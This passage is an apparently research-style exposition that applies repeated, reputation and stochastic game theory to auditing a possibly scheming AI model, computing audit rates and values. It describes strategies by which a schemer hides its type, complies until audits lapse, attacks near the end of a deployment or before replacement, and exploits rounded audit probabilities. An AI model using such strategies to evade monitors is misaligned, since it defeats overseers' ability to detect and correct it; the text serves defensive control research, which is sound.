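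Another of Renault's examples reverses the signs. The model submits either code or text, and only the model knows which of the two it does badly. The defender checks one kind of work each round and gains 1 if it catches the model submitting the kind it does badly. A model that hides its weakness by submitting each kind half the time concedes an average of 1/4. The non-revealing value is −*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 at both ends and negative in between, so the string runs straight across at 0. The model achieves this value by always submitting the kind it does well, which reveals its type immediately but in a way the defender can't use.

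Sometimes the informed player does best by revealing some of its information. In a third example, *u* is 0 when *p* is 1/2 but 1 when *p* is 1/4 or 3/4. The informed player picks its first action with probability 3/4 in one state and 1/4 in the other, which moves its opponent's belief from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4. It then repeats that action forever and gets 1. The splitting lemma is the general result that the informed player can move its opponent's belief to any set of new beliefs whose average is the old one.

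In the long run, the informed player can't do better than the concave envelope, because the other player's belief averages out to its starting point *p* and so can't keep moving by large amounts forever. Once the belief has nearly settled, the informed player is barely using its information, so it gets about *u* at the final belief. Since the final beliefs average to *p*, the overall payoff is at most cav *u*(*p*). In a game of *T* rounds, the informed player may exceed this limit by at most a constant divided by √*T*. In the example with the hidden weakness, the value at even odds is between 0.25 and 0.35 for 100 rounds, and between 0.25 and 0.26 for 10,000.

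The defender cannot track these beliefs unless it knows the model's strategy, which was also the difficulty with the compliance rate *c*. Renault describes a method, due to Kohlberg, that avoids this problem. The defender keeps a separate running average of what it would have lost in each possible state, and whenever an average exceeds its target, the defender chooses actions that bring that average back down. When the hidden weakness is equally likely to be in either place, the defender can hold both averages to about 1/4 without forming a belief about where the weakness is.

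### An honest type that doesn't play to win

Every type in Aumann and Maschler's model tries to beat the uninformed player, but an honest AI doesn't, so the splitting lemma doesn't apply. To raise the defender's suspicion from 0.20 to 0.50, a schemer would need an action that the honest type also sometimes takes. If the honest type always complies, an attack raises suspicion to 1 and compliance can only lower it or leave it unchanged, so the schemer can hide completely only by never attacking.

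A modeler can still apply the theorem by inventing payoffs that make attacking a bad choice for an honest model. The value of the repeated audit game is then 5*P*/7. The same value follows without invented payoffs. The defender can skip every audit until the first attack, then audit with probability 5/7 in every later round. It then loses nothing against an honest model. Against a schemer, it loses 10 once, which doesn't affect the long-run average, and then an average of 5/7 per round. A schemer can force this average loss by attacking with probability 1/14 in every round.

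At *P* = 0.20 the long-run loss is 1/7, compared with 5/7 for a single round. But few developers would want to wait for the first attack before auditing anything. This policy works only if the defender notices attacks on work it hasn't audited and a single attack does limited damage.

*The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) extends part of the theorem to any payoff that stays the same when a finite number of moves change. The informed player can still guarantee the concave envelope and no more, and it needs to reveal information only once, at the start. However, the uninformed player may no longer have a single strategy that holds the informed player to that amount. The extension doesn't cover this problem, because discounted losses and the harm from one disastrous attack can both change when a single move changes.

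The theory also treats the type as permanent, whereas retraining could turn an honest model into a scheming one or the reverse.

### Reputation

*Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) divides the players in reputation models into payoff types, which maximize a payoff, and commitment types, which follow a fixed rule. The honest model is a commitment type because it doesn't strategize, and the schemer is a payoff type that can imitate it.

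*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows how much a small chance of a commitment-like type can matter. In its game, a chain store faces a possible competitor in each of a series of markets. Fighting a competitor hurts the store more than giving way. If everyone knows this, the store gives way in the last market, so fighting in the second-to-last market deters no one. The same reasoning applies to each earlier market, so the store never fights. The paper then supposes that competitors slightly suspect the store enjoys fighting. An ordinary store now fights to maintain that suspicion, and competitors stay away until near the end. In the paper's example, a suspicion of one in a thousand is enough to deter them when more than ten markets remain.

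The same reasoning applies to a version of the audit game in which the model can see whether an audit is coming. The defender loses 1 from an audit, during which the model complies. Without an audit, the defender loses 10 if the model attacks and nothing if it complies, so it is willing to skip an audit if the model will comply with probability at least 0.9. The schemer has its own payoffs, gaining 3 from an attack, 1 from complying in an unaudited round and nothing in an audited round. The defender detects every attack after it happens, so once the schemer attacks, the defender knows its type and audits every remaining round.

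With *n* rounds left, the defender skips the audit whenever the probability that the model is honest exceeds 0.9ⁿ. If the prior probability of scheming is 0.20, this holds as long as at least three rounds remain. In the equilibrium of a 100-round deployment, the defender skips the first 97 audits and even a schemer complies in those rounds, so the defender's estimate stays at 0.20. If the schemer hasn't attacked yet, it attacks with probability 6 percent in round 98. If it still hasn't attacked and the defender skips the audit, it attacks with probability 53 percent in round 99 and with certainty in round 100.

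The defender's total expected loss is about 2.1, far less than the 100 it would lose by auditing everything. It can't simply promise to audit the last three rounds, because the schemer would then attack in round 97, its last chance. The low total also depends on the schemer's payoffs. A schemer that cared about the size of the harm would use its one unaudited attack on the most dangerous task, and the loss might be far more than 10.

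*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) proved a more general result about a long-lived player facing opponents who each play once but see the whole history. If there is any chance that the long-lived player is committed to the fixed action it would most like to commit to, then in every equilibrium a sufficiently patient player gets nearly as much as if it could commit. Mailath explains that the opponents cannot be surprised too many times.

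In the audit game, a defender that looks only at the current round audits when it thinks the probability of an attack is at least 1/14. Each time it audits and finds the work clean, its probability that the model is honest rises by a factor of at least 14/13. If that probability starts at 0.80, this can happen at most three times, because a fourth would push it above 1. Even a defender that starts 99 percent sure the model is scheming can find clean work at most 62 times. A patient schemer can therefore comply until this defender stops auditing, but this does not work against a defender that has committed to its audit rate.

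These results apply when opponents see every action. Mailath reports that if opponents see only noisy signals, such as audits that sometimes miss attacks, reputations are temporary under fairly general conditions. Eventually the strategic type has an incentive to cheat a little, and its opponents learn that it is strategic. This helps a defender only somewhat, because it doesn't limit the harm a schemer does before the defender learns its type.

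A reputation is also worth less if the game might end. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies games in which the players' actions affect the chance that the game ends, and finds that a reputation can then be useless even to a patient player whose actions everyone sees. A schemer that expects its developer to replace it soon is in a similar position. In the 100-round example, it would start attacking within the three rounds before it expects to be replaced.

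## Games with many rounds and changing states

In the last section's 100-round deployment, a single attack changed every later round, because the defender then knew the model's type and audited everything. Actions in other deployments can also affect later rounds. A caught model may lose its access, and a wasted audit may leave fewer audits for later. Shapley (1953) gave the general model for such games in *Stochastic Games*.

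### Shapley's equation

A stochastic game moves among a finite number of states. In state *s*, the defender chooses an action *i* and the adversary chooses an action *j*, without seeing each other's choice. The defender loses *L*(*s*, *i*, *j*), and the game moves to state *s*′ with probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *i*, *j*). Both sides see the actions and the new state before the next round. Each side therefore has to weigh the loss in this round against the state that follows.

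In Shapley's original model, every round has some chance of ending the game, whatever the players do, so play ends after a finite number of rounds with probability 1 (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Stochastic game*). In later models, the game usually runs forever, and losses are discounted by a factor *γ* below 1 for each further round. The two versions are equivalent. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019) note in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* that 1 − *γ* can be read as the probability that the game stops after each round. A discount factor of 0.9 therefore describes a deployment that lasts ten rounds on average and could end after any of them.

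Suppose the players already knew the value *v*(*s*′) of starting from each state. The current round would then be an ordinary one-round game, with this entry for each pair of actions:

*L*(*s*, *i*, *j*) + *γ* Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *i*, *j*) *v*(*s*′), summed over the next states *s*′.

The value of state *s* is the value of that table. This is Shapley's equation:

*v*(*s*) = val [*L*(*s*, *i*, *j*) + *γ* Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *i*, *j*) *v*(*s*′)],

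where "val" stands for the minimax value over both sides' mixed strategies. There is one equation and one unknown for each state. The unknowns appear on both sides, so it isn't obvious that a solution exists or that there is only one.

### Why there is exactly one solution

The proof treats the right-hand side as a procedure, *T*. It takes a list of guesses, one for each state, puts them into the tables in place of *v*, and returns the values of the tables. A solution is a list that *T* leaves unchanged. The argument has four steps:

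1. If no entry of a table changes by more than *d*, its value changes by at most *d*. The defender can keep its old strategy, and its guarantee rises by at most *d*. The adversary can do the same from the other side.
2. Take two lists of guesses that differ by at most *D* in every state. The procedure averages the guesses and multiplies them by *γ*, so the entries of the two sets of tables differ by at most *γD*. By the first step, the results also differ by at most *γD*. *T* is therefore a contraction, meaning that it brings any two lists closer together by at least a fixed factor.
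3. If both lists were solutions, *T* would leave the distance between them unchanged. But it also reduces that distance to at most *γ* times what it was, so the distance must be zero and there is at most one solution.
4. Start from any list and apply *T* again and again. Each change is at most *γ* times the previous one, so the changes add up to a finite amount and the lists settle on a limit, which *T* leaves unchanged.

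The solution must also be an amount that the players can guarantee. Sorin, in *Discounted Stochastic Games*, shows this by having one player use an optimal mixture for the current state's table in every round. If the defender does so, its expected discounted loss over the first *n* rounds, plus *γ*ⁿ times the expected value of the state reached, is at most *v*(*s*). The second term vanishes as *n* grows, so the defender's total expected discounted loss is at most *v*(*s*). The same argument for the adversary gives the matching lower bound.

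Both sides therefore have optimal strategies that are stationary, meaning that they depend only on the current state and not on how the game got there or how long it has lasted. Sorin's proof also limits the effect of small mistakes. If the defender's mixture is within *ε* of optimal in every table, its guarantee for the whole game is within *ε*/(1 − *γ*) of the best, which is 10*ε* when *γ* = 0.9.

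### The audit game with withdrawal

Suppose the audit game continues round after round with *γ* = 0.9, and the defender withdraws the model as soon as an audit catches an attack. All losses then stop. The game has two states, "deployed" with an unknown value *v* and "withdrawn" with a value of 0. Write *w* = 0.9*v* for the discounted value of staying deployed. The table for the deployed state is

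| | Adversary complies | Adversary attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender audits** | 1 + *w* | −3 |
| **Defender skips** | *w* | 10 + *w* |

If the defender audits with probability *a*, its expected loss is *a* + *w* when the model complies and −3*a* + (1 − *a*)(10 + *w*) when it attacks. Setting these equal gives

*a* = 10/(14 + *w*).

The value satisfies *v* = *a* + 0.9*v*, so *v* = 10*a* and *w* = 9*a*. Substituting *w* = 9*a* into the formula for *a* gives 9*a*² + 14*a* = 10, so the audit rate is about 0.53 and the value is about 5.32. The adversary makes the defender indifferent by attacking with probability 1/(14 + *w*), or about 0.053.

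The contraction proof also gives a way to compute these numbers. Applying *T* repeatedly, starting from a guess of 0, gives 0.71, 1.33 and 1.85, the values of deployments that last one, two and three rounds. After 50 steps the result is within 0.03 of 5.32.

Without withdrawal, the defender would face the original game in every round and lose 5/7 each time, for a discounted total of about 7.14. Withdrawal reduces that loss by a quarter, with fewer audits. The defender can audit less because, as in the inspection game, its audit rate depends on the adversary's payoffs. If an attack is audited, the adversary now also loses all the harm it could have done later, which is worth *w*, or about 4.8, so a lower audit rate is enough to remove the incentive to attack. Catching an attack is also worth more to the defender now, which lowers the attack rate from 0.071 to 0.053.

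The longer the deployment, the more the adversary has to lose:

| Discount factor | Average number of rounds | Audit rate | Attack rate | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.071 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.68 | 0.068 | 1.36 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.53 | 0.053 | 5.32 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 25.5 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 93.3 |

The low audit rates are safe only if the deployment is likely to continue. If a defender audits with probability 0.53 and then has to end the deployment after one round, its expected loss from an attack is 3.1, compared with 0.71 at the one-round rate. If both sides know that the deployment lasts exactly ten rounds, and there is no discounting, the defender should audit the first round with probability 0.51 and raise the rate each round until it reaches 5/7 in the last, when the threat of withdrawal no longer has any effect.

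The benefit of withdrawing a caught model also depends on what replaces it. If the replacement is also scheming, the losses continue, the adversary's side loses nothing from the withdrawal, and the best audit rate returns to 5/7. Imperfect audits have a smaller effect. If audits miss 10 percent of attacks and a model is withdrawn only when caught, the best audit rate rises to about 0.58 and the value of the game to about 5.8.

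### Three ways to score a long deployment

Discounting is one of three common ways to turn an endless series of losses into a single number. The long-run average is the total loss over the first *n* rounds divided by *n*, as *n* grows without bound. A reachability objective uses only the probability that the game ever enters a certain set of states, such as those in which a catastrophe has happened, and disregards the losses in single rounds. The side that tries to keep the game out of those states has a safety objective.

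In the audit game with withdrawal, the three objectives lead to very different audit rates. In the last column of this table, a single unaudited attack counts as a catastrophe. Each entry is for the adversary strategy that is worst for that column.

| Audit rate | Discounted loss (*γ* = 0.9) | Long-run average loss | Probability of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90.6 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.53 | 5.3 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
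| 0.71 | 7.1 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Discounted loss measures the total expected harm from a deployment that may end at any time. It suits a model that its developer will replace within months. The result depends on *γ*, so the developer needs some idea of how long the deployment will last.

The long-run average measures the rate of loss in a deployment with no planned end, so losses that eventually stop don't affect it. At an audit rate of 0.01, a model that attacks in every round gets 99 attacks past the defender on average, for a total loss of 990. The defender then catches the model, the losses stop, and the average goes to zero. By this measure, the model does the most harm by complying forever, because the defender then wastes an audit in one round out of a hundred on average. This objective suits small, recurring losses but is a poor measure of attacks that do lasting damage.

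For irreversible harm, the natural objective is to minimize the probability that a catastrophe ever happens. The defender should then audit everything, because this objective does not penalize audits. It also treats a catastrophe tomorrow the same as one in a thousand years. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) treats this reachability objective as a special case of the long-run average. Suppose the game stays in the catastrophic state forever once it gets there, and the defender loses 1 in each round spent there and 0 in every other round. The expected long-run average loss is then the probability of a catastrophe.

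The discounted and average objectives converge as the players become more patient. Multiplying the discounted value by 1 − *γ* turns it into an average per round. *The Asymptotic Theory of Stochastic Games* (Bewley and Kohlberg, 1976) proved that this average has a limit as *γ* approaches 1, and that the average value of the *n*-round game approaches the same limit as *n* grows. It also showed that the discounted value can be written as a series in fractional powers of the discount rate. In the audit game with withdrawal, the average loss per round is roughly the square root of 10(1 − *γ*), so it goes to zero slowly and is still 0.09 at *γ* = 0.999.

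### The Big Match

This limit gives the value of a very long deployment when the defender knows its length, but it doesn't show that one strategy works for every long deployment. Gillette's Big Match, a game from 1957, shows how hard it can be to find such a strategy.

In an audit version, the defender learns after each round whether the model attacked. The defender's one irreversible move is to stop everything for a full investigation. If the model is attacking in that round, the investigation succeeds and the defender loses nothing after that. If the model is complying, the investigation finds nothing, the safeguards lose all support, and the defender loses 1 in every later round.

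| | Model complies | Model attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender investigates** | 1, forever | 0, forever |
| **Defender continues** | 0, this round | 1, this round |

The model can force an average loss of 1/2 by flipping a coin in every round. If the defender knows how many rounds there are, it can keep the average loss from exceeding 1/2 by investigating with probability 1/(*n* + 1) when *n* rounds are left. In the discounted game, it investigates with probability (1 − *γ*)/(2 − *γ*) in every round, which is 1/11 for *γ* = 0.9.

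Both rules fail if the game goes on indefinitely. If the defender investigates with the same positive probability in every round, a model that always complies only has to wait, because the defender is certain to eventually investigate and find nothing. If the probability is zero, the model attacks in every round. Either way, the long-run average loss is 1, the worst possible.

Letting the probability of investigating depend on the round number doesn't help. If the defender is certain to investigate eventually, the model always complies. If not, then after some round, a defender that hasn't yet investigated will almost certainly never do so. The model complies until that round and attacks in every round afterward.

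A good strategy therefore has to respond to what the model has done. David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found one in 1968. In the audit version, the defender keeps a score that starts at a whole number *M*, rises by 1 after each compliant round and falls by 1 after each attack. At a score of *k*, the defender investigates with probability 1/(*k* + 1)². With *M* = 9, the defender has a 1 in 100 chance of investigating in the first round, and is certain to investigate if attacks ever outnumber compliant rounds by nine.

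Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, gives a short proof that this works. Translated into losses, it shows that the average over *n* rounds is at most

1/2 + 1/(2(*M* + 1)) + *M*/(2*n*),

whatever the model does. With *M* = 9 this is 0.55 + 4.5/*n*, and a larger *M* brings the limit as close to 1/2 as the defender likes.

While the game continues, attacks can outnumber compliant rounds by at most *M*. The average loss up to that point is therefore barely above 1/2, and the last term of the bound covers the excess. The proof must also limit the risk of investigating at the wrong time. Let *c*(*k*) = 1/2 + 1/(2(*k* + 1)) be the claimed limit for a score of *k*, so that *c*(9) = 0.55. If the model complies at this score, the defender makes a permanent mistake with probability 0.01 and otherwise moves to a score of 10, which gives 0.01 + 0.99 × *c*(10) = 0.55. If the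 model attacks, the defender stops it for good with probability 0.01 and otherwise moves to a score of 8, which gives 0.99 × *c*(8) = 0.55, so the model can't raise the limit either way.

Against a model that never attacks, the probability of investigating falls so fast that the defender has only a 1 in 10 chance of ever wrongly investigating it. A model that takes advantage of this low probability to attack lowers its score and makes an investigation more likely just when one would succeed.

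The score has no upper limit, so the defender's memory has to grow with the length of the game. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025), in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, proved that about log *n* memory states are enough for *n* rounds of any stochastic game, whereas earlier strategies needed about *n*. They also proved that in the Big Match, a fixed number of memory states is worthless if the opponent can see which one the player is in. According to *The Big Match with a Clock and a Bit of Memory*, a clock or a finite memory is worthless alone, but a strategy that uses both can do well. The player still has to count the rounds, and that count grows without limit.

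### One strategy for every long deployment

For years, no one knew whether every stochastic game has a strategy like Blackwell and Ferguson's. Elon Kohlberg extended their idea in 1974 to all games in which the state can change at most once, and Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved the general result in 1981. *Stochastic games have a value* (Mertens and Neyman, 1982) states it for every zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions. For every *ε* above 0, the defender has a strategy that keeps its expected average loss below the value plus *ε* in every deployment longer than some number of rounds *N*. The adversary has a strategy that keeps that loss above the value minus *ε* in these long deployments. The value is the limit that Bewley and Kohlberg found, and the same strategies work if the game never ends.

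In each round, the defender plays a stationary strategy that is optimal in the discounted game for the current discount factor *γ*. It moves *γ* closer to 1 after low losses, which makes it more patient, and lowers *γ* after high losses, which gives more weight to the near future. In the Big Match, a patient defender rarely investigates and an impatient one often does, so this general strategy behaves much like the score-based one.

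The proof has to show that changing the discount factor so often doesn't hurt the defender. The fractional powers help because they imply that the discounted values change by only a finite total amount as *γ* approaches 1. With small enough adjustments, the expected value of the current state never gets much worse for the defender. Its average loss then can't stay far above that value for long, because high losses would keep pushing the defender toward short-term play.

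This is a strong result for a developer that doesn't know how long a model will stay in use, because a single policy is nearly optimal for every sufficiently long deployment. But the theorem doesn't limit how large *N* may be, so a real deployment may end before the guarantee applies. The strategy also depends on knowing the loss from every round, as Attia and Oliu-Barton point out. A defender that never learns about the attacks it failed to audit therefore can't follow it.

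Memory is also unnecessary in many games. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman list two classes in which stationary strategies are nearly optimal in the long run: turn-based games, in which only one side moves at a time, and games in which every state keeps coming back whatever the players do. The Big Match belongs to neither, since both sides choose at once and one choice is final. The audit game with withdrawal also has both features, but auditing at a small constant rate is nearly optimal. The defender loses 1 on a wasted audit and nothing else changes, whereas a mistimed investigation in the Big Match is permanent.

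### Very small probabilities

Reachability games need less memory than the Big Match, because both sides have nearly optimal stationary strategies. The difficulty is in the probabilities these strategies use. The simplest case is Hide-or-Run, a snowball game that *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman) adapted from earlier work. In audit terms, the defender has one audit left and no deadline. The model can wait or attack in each round, and an unaudited attack is a catastrophe. If the defender uses its audit while the model waits, the model can then attack without being audited.

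Suppose the model attacks with probability *p* in each round. Whenever the defender uses its audit, the defender catches the model with probability *p*. If the defender never uses the audit, the model eventually attacks and succeeds. The model therefore succeeds with probability at least 1 − *p*. By making *p* smaller, the model can bring its chance of success as close to 1 as it likes, but it can't reach 1, because *p* = 0 means never attacking. This is the limit of Dresher's game with one audit, in which the defender's position gets steadily worse as the number of rounds grows.

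Succeeding with probability 1 − *ε* at one such choice requires a probability of about *ε*, and several choices in a row require far smaller probabilities. Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen show this in *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience* with a game called Purgatory. A climber starts at the lowest of *n* levels. In each round a guard hides a coin as heads or tails, and the climber guesses which. A correct guess takes the climber up one level, and a correct guess at the top wins the game. A wrong guess of heads sends the climber back to the bottom, while a wrong guess of tails loses the game.

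Tails is the dangerous guess, but a climber who never guesses tails at some level can't get past a guard who always hides tails there. Suppose the climber wants to lose with probability at most *ε*. At the top level they can guess tails with probability about *ε*. If the guard always hides tails there, the climber needs about 1/*ε* visits to get through, and must climb the lower levels before each one. The total risk of these climbs must stay below *ε*, so each can carry a risk of only about *ε*². The same argument squares the permitted risk again at each lower level, to *ε*⁴, then *ε*⁸, and so on. At the bottom, the climber guesses tails with a probability of about *ε* to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹.

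This number is doubly exponentially small, because the exponent grows exponentially with the number of levels. With seven levels and a target of winning three times in four, the strategy that Hansen and colleagues construct guesses tails at the bottom with probability 4⁻⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. They prove that every stationary strategy that reaches the target must use some probability below about 3 × 10⁻³⁵. Any strategy that reaches the target, even one with memory, lets the guard hold the climber for roughly 10²⁵ years at one round a day.

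In Purgatory, only the side trying to reach the target needs such small probabilities, since any strategy is optimal for the guard. *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen, 2015) showed that a defender, whose aim is to keep the game out of a bad state, can need them too. In the paper's Purgatory Duel, a fair coin decides before each attempt which side climbs and which side guards. The defender wins if its own climb succeeds or if the game goes on forever. Because it spends half the attempts as the climber, it needs doubly exponentially small probabilities to play nearly optimally.

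The researchers built these examples to be worst cases. Chatterjee and colleagues also found that the defender needs only exponentially small probabilities when the number of different values among the states is fixed, even if the number of states grows. If every state is either certainly safe or certainly lost, the defender doesn't need to randomize. The problem depends on the players choosing simultaneously. De Alfaro and colleagues note that in turn-based games without chance moves, a player who can get arbitrarily close to certain success can also succeed with certainty, without randomizing.

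### Audit rates with limited precision

A real defender sets its rates in round numbers, such as whole percentages, so it has some smallest positive probability *r*. In the Big Match, this is enough to remove the long-run guarantee. Suppose the defender's rule depends only on the record of play, which the model also sees, and its probability of investigating is always either zero or at least *r*. The model can comply whenever that probability is positive and attack whenever it is zero. If the probability is positive in infinitely many rounds, the defender is certain to investigate a compliant model at some point. If it is positive in only finitely many rounds, the model eventually attacks in every round without risk. The long-run average loss is 1 in both cases, while the game's value is 1/2.

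Under Blackwell and Ferguson's rule with *r* = 1/1,000, a defender that rounds probabilities below *r* down to zero never investigates at scores above 30. The model can build its score up to 30 and then alternate, complying at 30 and attacking at 31. In each pair of rounds, there is a 1 in 961 chance that the defender investigates while the model is complying, so the defender makes this mistake after about 1,900 rounds on average.

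Coarse probabilities can hurt a player even more in reachability games. Hansen and colleagues' bounds imply that in Purgatory with 20 levels, a climber using a stationary strategy with no positive probability below 1/1,000 can't guarantee even a 1 in 16,000 chance of winning. With unlimited precision, the climber could win with a probability as close to 1 as they liked.

Tiny probabilities are hard to use mainly because they take so many rounds to have an effect. Over *N* rounds, an event with probability *p* in each round happens with probability at most *Np*, so in a deployment of a million rounds, an audit rate of 10⁻³⁵ has practically the same effect as no audits. A defender with a fixed horizon can therefore drop probabilities far below 1/*N* at almost no loss. A defender needs them only for a guarantee that covers unlimited time. Generating them is less of a problem. To act with probability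 2⁻¹²⁸, a defender can flip a coin up to 128 times, stopping at the first tails, and act only if all 128 flips land heads. Writing such numbers out in full is harder, since the number of digits roughly doubles with each level of Purgatory.

This favors discounted loss as the objective for a deployment of limited length. Chatterjee and colleagues report that nearly optimal strategies in discounted games need probabilities that are at most exponentially small. In the audit game with withdrawal, ordinary rounding does little harm. At *γ* = 0.9, rounding the audit rate up from 0.532 to 0.55 raises the guarantee from 5.32 to 5.5, while rounding it down to 0.5 raises the guarantee to 6.4, so the defender should round up. The direction of rounding matters more over longer deployments. At *γ* = 0.999, the best audit rate is 0.093 and the value is 93. Rounding up to 0.10 gives a guarantee of 100,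 while rounding down to 0.05 gives one of about 184.

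## Computing the value when both sides see the state

We found the value of the audit game with withdrawal by solving one quadratic equation. A game with a thousand states has a thousand equations that depend on one another, and the time a computer needs to solve them depends on who moves when and how the defender scores its losses. In this section, both sides see the current state and all earlier actions. A game's size is the length of its full description, with a separate entry for every state, action, loss and probability.

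An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve. NP contains the problems whose yes answers all have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time, and coNP contains the problems whose no answers all have such proofs. In quasipolynomial time, which lies between polynomial and exponential time, the exponent can grow with the input's length, but only as fast as a fixed power of the length's logarithm.

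### Checking a fixed rule

The easiest task is to find the guarantee of a stationary strategy that the defender has already chosen. Let *σ*(*i* | *s*) be the probability that the defender takes action *i* in state *s*. If the adversary takes action *j* there, the expected loss and the probability of moving to state *s*′ are averages over the defender's draw:

*L*_σ(*s*, *j*) = Σ *σ*(*i* | *s*) *L*(*s*, *i*, *j*) and *P*_σ(*s*′ | *s*, *j*) = Σ *σ*(*i* | *s*) *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *i*, *j*), where both sums are over *i*.

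The defender's draws now work like any other chance move, so the adversary faces a Markov decision process. A linear program finds its best response in polynomial time. The program minimizes the sum of *v*(*s*) over all states, subject to

*v*(*s*) ≥ *L*_σ(*s*, *j*) + *γ* Σ *P*_σ(*s*′ | *s*, *j*) *v*(*s*′)

for every state *s* and every adversary action *j*. The losses that a best response causes satisfy all these constraints. Any other list of numbers that satisfies them is at least as high in every state, so minimizing the sum finds the right list.

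Suppose that in the audit game with withdrawal, the defender audits half the work and *γ* = 0.9. The constraints are *v* ≥ 0.5 + 0.9*v* for compliance and *v* ≥ 3.5 + 0.45*v* for an attack. The smallest *v* that satisfies both is about 6.36. At that value the attack constraint holds with equality, so the adversary's best response is to attack every time.

Designing a rule is harder than checking one because the audit rate *a* is then also unknown. The attack constraint becomes *v* ≥ −3*a* + (1 − *a*)(10 + 0.9*v*), which multiplies *a* by *v*, so the program is no longer linear.

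The number of arithmetic operations needed to check a rule now depends only on the number of states and actions, not on the number of digits in values such as the audit rate. In older polynomial-time algorithms for linear programs, it grew with the number of digits in the data. OpenAI removed this dependence in November 2026 with a strongly polynomial algorithm. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts this as one of two big open problems in optimization that OpenAI solved that week.

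The adversary faces a Markov decision process only while the defender's rule stays fixed. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that a player can treat the others as part of its environment if their strategies are fixed, but not if they are learning. If a defender keeps adjusting its audits while a red team trains an attack, the trained attack may be a best response to a rule the defender no longer uses. A fixed rule can still use some memory, because the modeler can add that memory to the state. For example, a rule that depends on which of the last three pieces the defender audited needs eight times as many states.

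### Turn-based games

The standard turn-based games are Anne Condon's simple stochastic games, which are played on a graph. Each vertex belongs to one of the two players or to chance, and one player tries to reach a target while the other tries to prevent it.

In an audit version of the game, the auditor might get tired. Before each piece of work, if the auditor isn't tired, the defender chooses a light audit, which misses 20 percent of attacks, or a thorough one, which misses 10 percent but leaves the auditor tired for the next piece. When the auditor is tired, the defender has no choice of audit, and 50 percent of attacks are missed. The model sees which audit it faces and either attacks or waits. A missed attack is a catastrophe, and a caught one ends the deployment safely. If the model waits, the deployment ends with probability 1/10 and otherwise continues.

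Let *F* be the probability of a catastrophe when the auditor is fresh, and *T* the probability when the auditor is tired. The model should attack a tired auditor, so *T* = 0.5. If the defender always chooses the thorough audit, the model waits one round and attacks the tired auditor, which gives *F* = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the defender always chooses the light audit, waiting gains the model nothing and *F* = 0.2. The light audit is therefore better, although it misses twice as many attacks as the thorough one.

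Neither side needs to randomize in a turn-based game, because there is no simultaneous choice to hide. An optimal rule assigns one action to each state. Trying every rule would take too long, since 100 states with two actions each allow about 10³⁰ rules.

Deciding whether the value is at most a given number is in both NP and coNP. The rule "always choose the light audit" proves that the defender can keep the probability of a catastrophe to at most 0.25, because the adversary's best response to it, which a computer can find in polynomial time, gives a probability of 0.2. The adversary's rule "wait during thorough audits and attack otherwise" proves that the defender can't get the probability below 0.15, because the defender's best response to it also gives 0.2. Problems in both classes are unlikely to be NP-hard, because if one were, NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists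 doubt.

Dorfman and Zwick (2026) note in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* that a best response to an optimal strategy need not itself be optimal. In the example, attacking every time is a best response to light audits, but it guarantees the model only 0.1, because a defender facing that rule would switch to thorough audits. A red team that finds the best attack on one set of safeguards has therefore measured those safeguards, but it hasn't shown whether better ones exist.

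### Value iteration and strategy iteration

Value iteration starts with a guess for each state's value and repeatedly applies the procedure *T* from the proof of Shapley's equation. If the guess is 0.5 for both states in the tired-auditor game, the estimate of *F* falls by 10% each round and reaches 0.2 after nine rounds.

This method is slow when a deployment is unlikely to end soon. If the probability of ending after each round were one in a million instead of one in ten, the calculation would take about 916,000 iterations. Each extra zero after the decimal point in that probability adds one digit to the input but multiplies the number of iterations by ten, so the running time can be exponential in the length of the input. Starting from a guess of 0 takes only two iterations in this game, but other games are slow from that starting point too.

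Strategy iteration repeatedly improves a rule instead of a list of guesses. It computes the other side's best response to the current rule, looks for actions that would do better given the resulting values, and switches to them. Suppose the defender starts with thorough audits, so *F* = 0.45. Switching to a light audit for one round would give 0.2 if the model attacks and 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 if it waits. The model would choose the larger value, which is still below 0.45, so the defender switches. The new rule has *F* = 0.2, no further switch improves it, and the algorithm stops.

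Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, proved that with *n* states, *m* actions in total and a discount factor of *γ*, the number of rounds is at most proportional to

*m*/(1 − *γ*) × log(*n*/(1 − *γ*)).

For any fixed *γ*, this makes strategy iteration strongly polynomial. If *γ* is part of the input and can be arbitrarily close to 1, earlier results by Friedmann and Fearnley show that strategy iteration can take exponentially many rounds.

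A single linear program can solve a Markov decision process, but the same approach doesn't work for these games. In the adversary's states, *v*(*s*) must be at least as large as the value of every option, while in the defender's states it must be no larger than the value of any option. Minimizing the sum of the values lowers *v*(*s*) to the right number in the adversary's states but too far in the defender's. Hansen and colleagues report that natural attempts at a compact linear program fail.

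### Faster algorithms in late 2026

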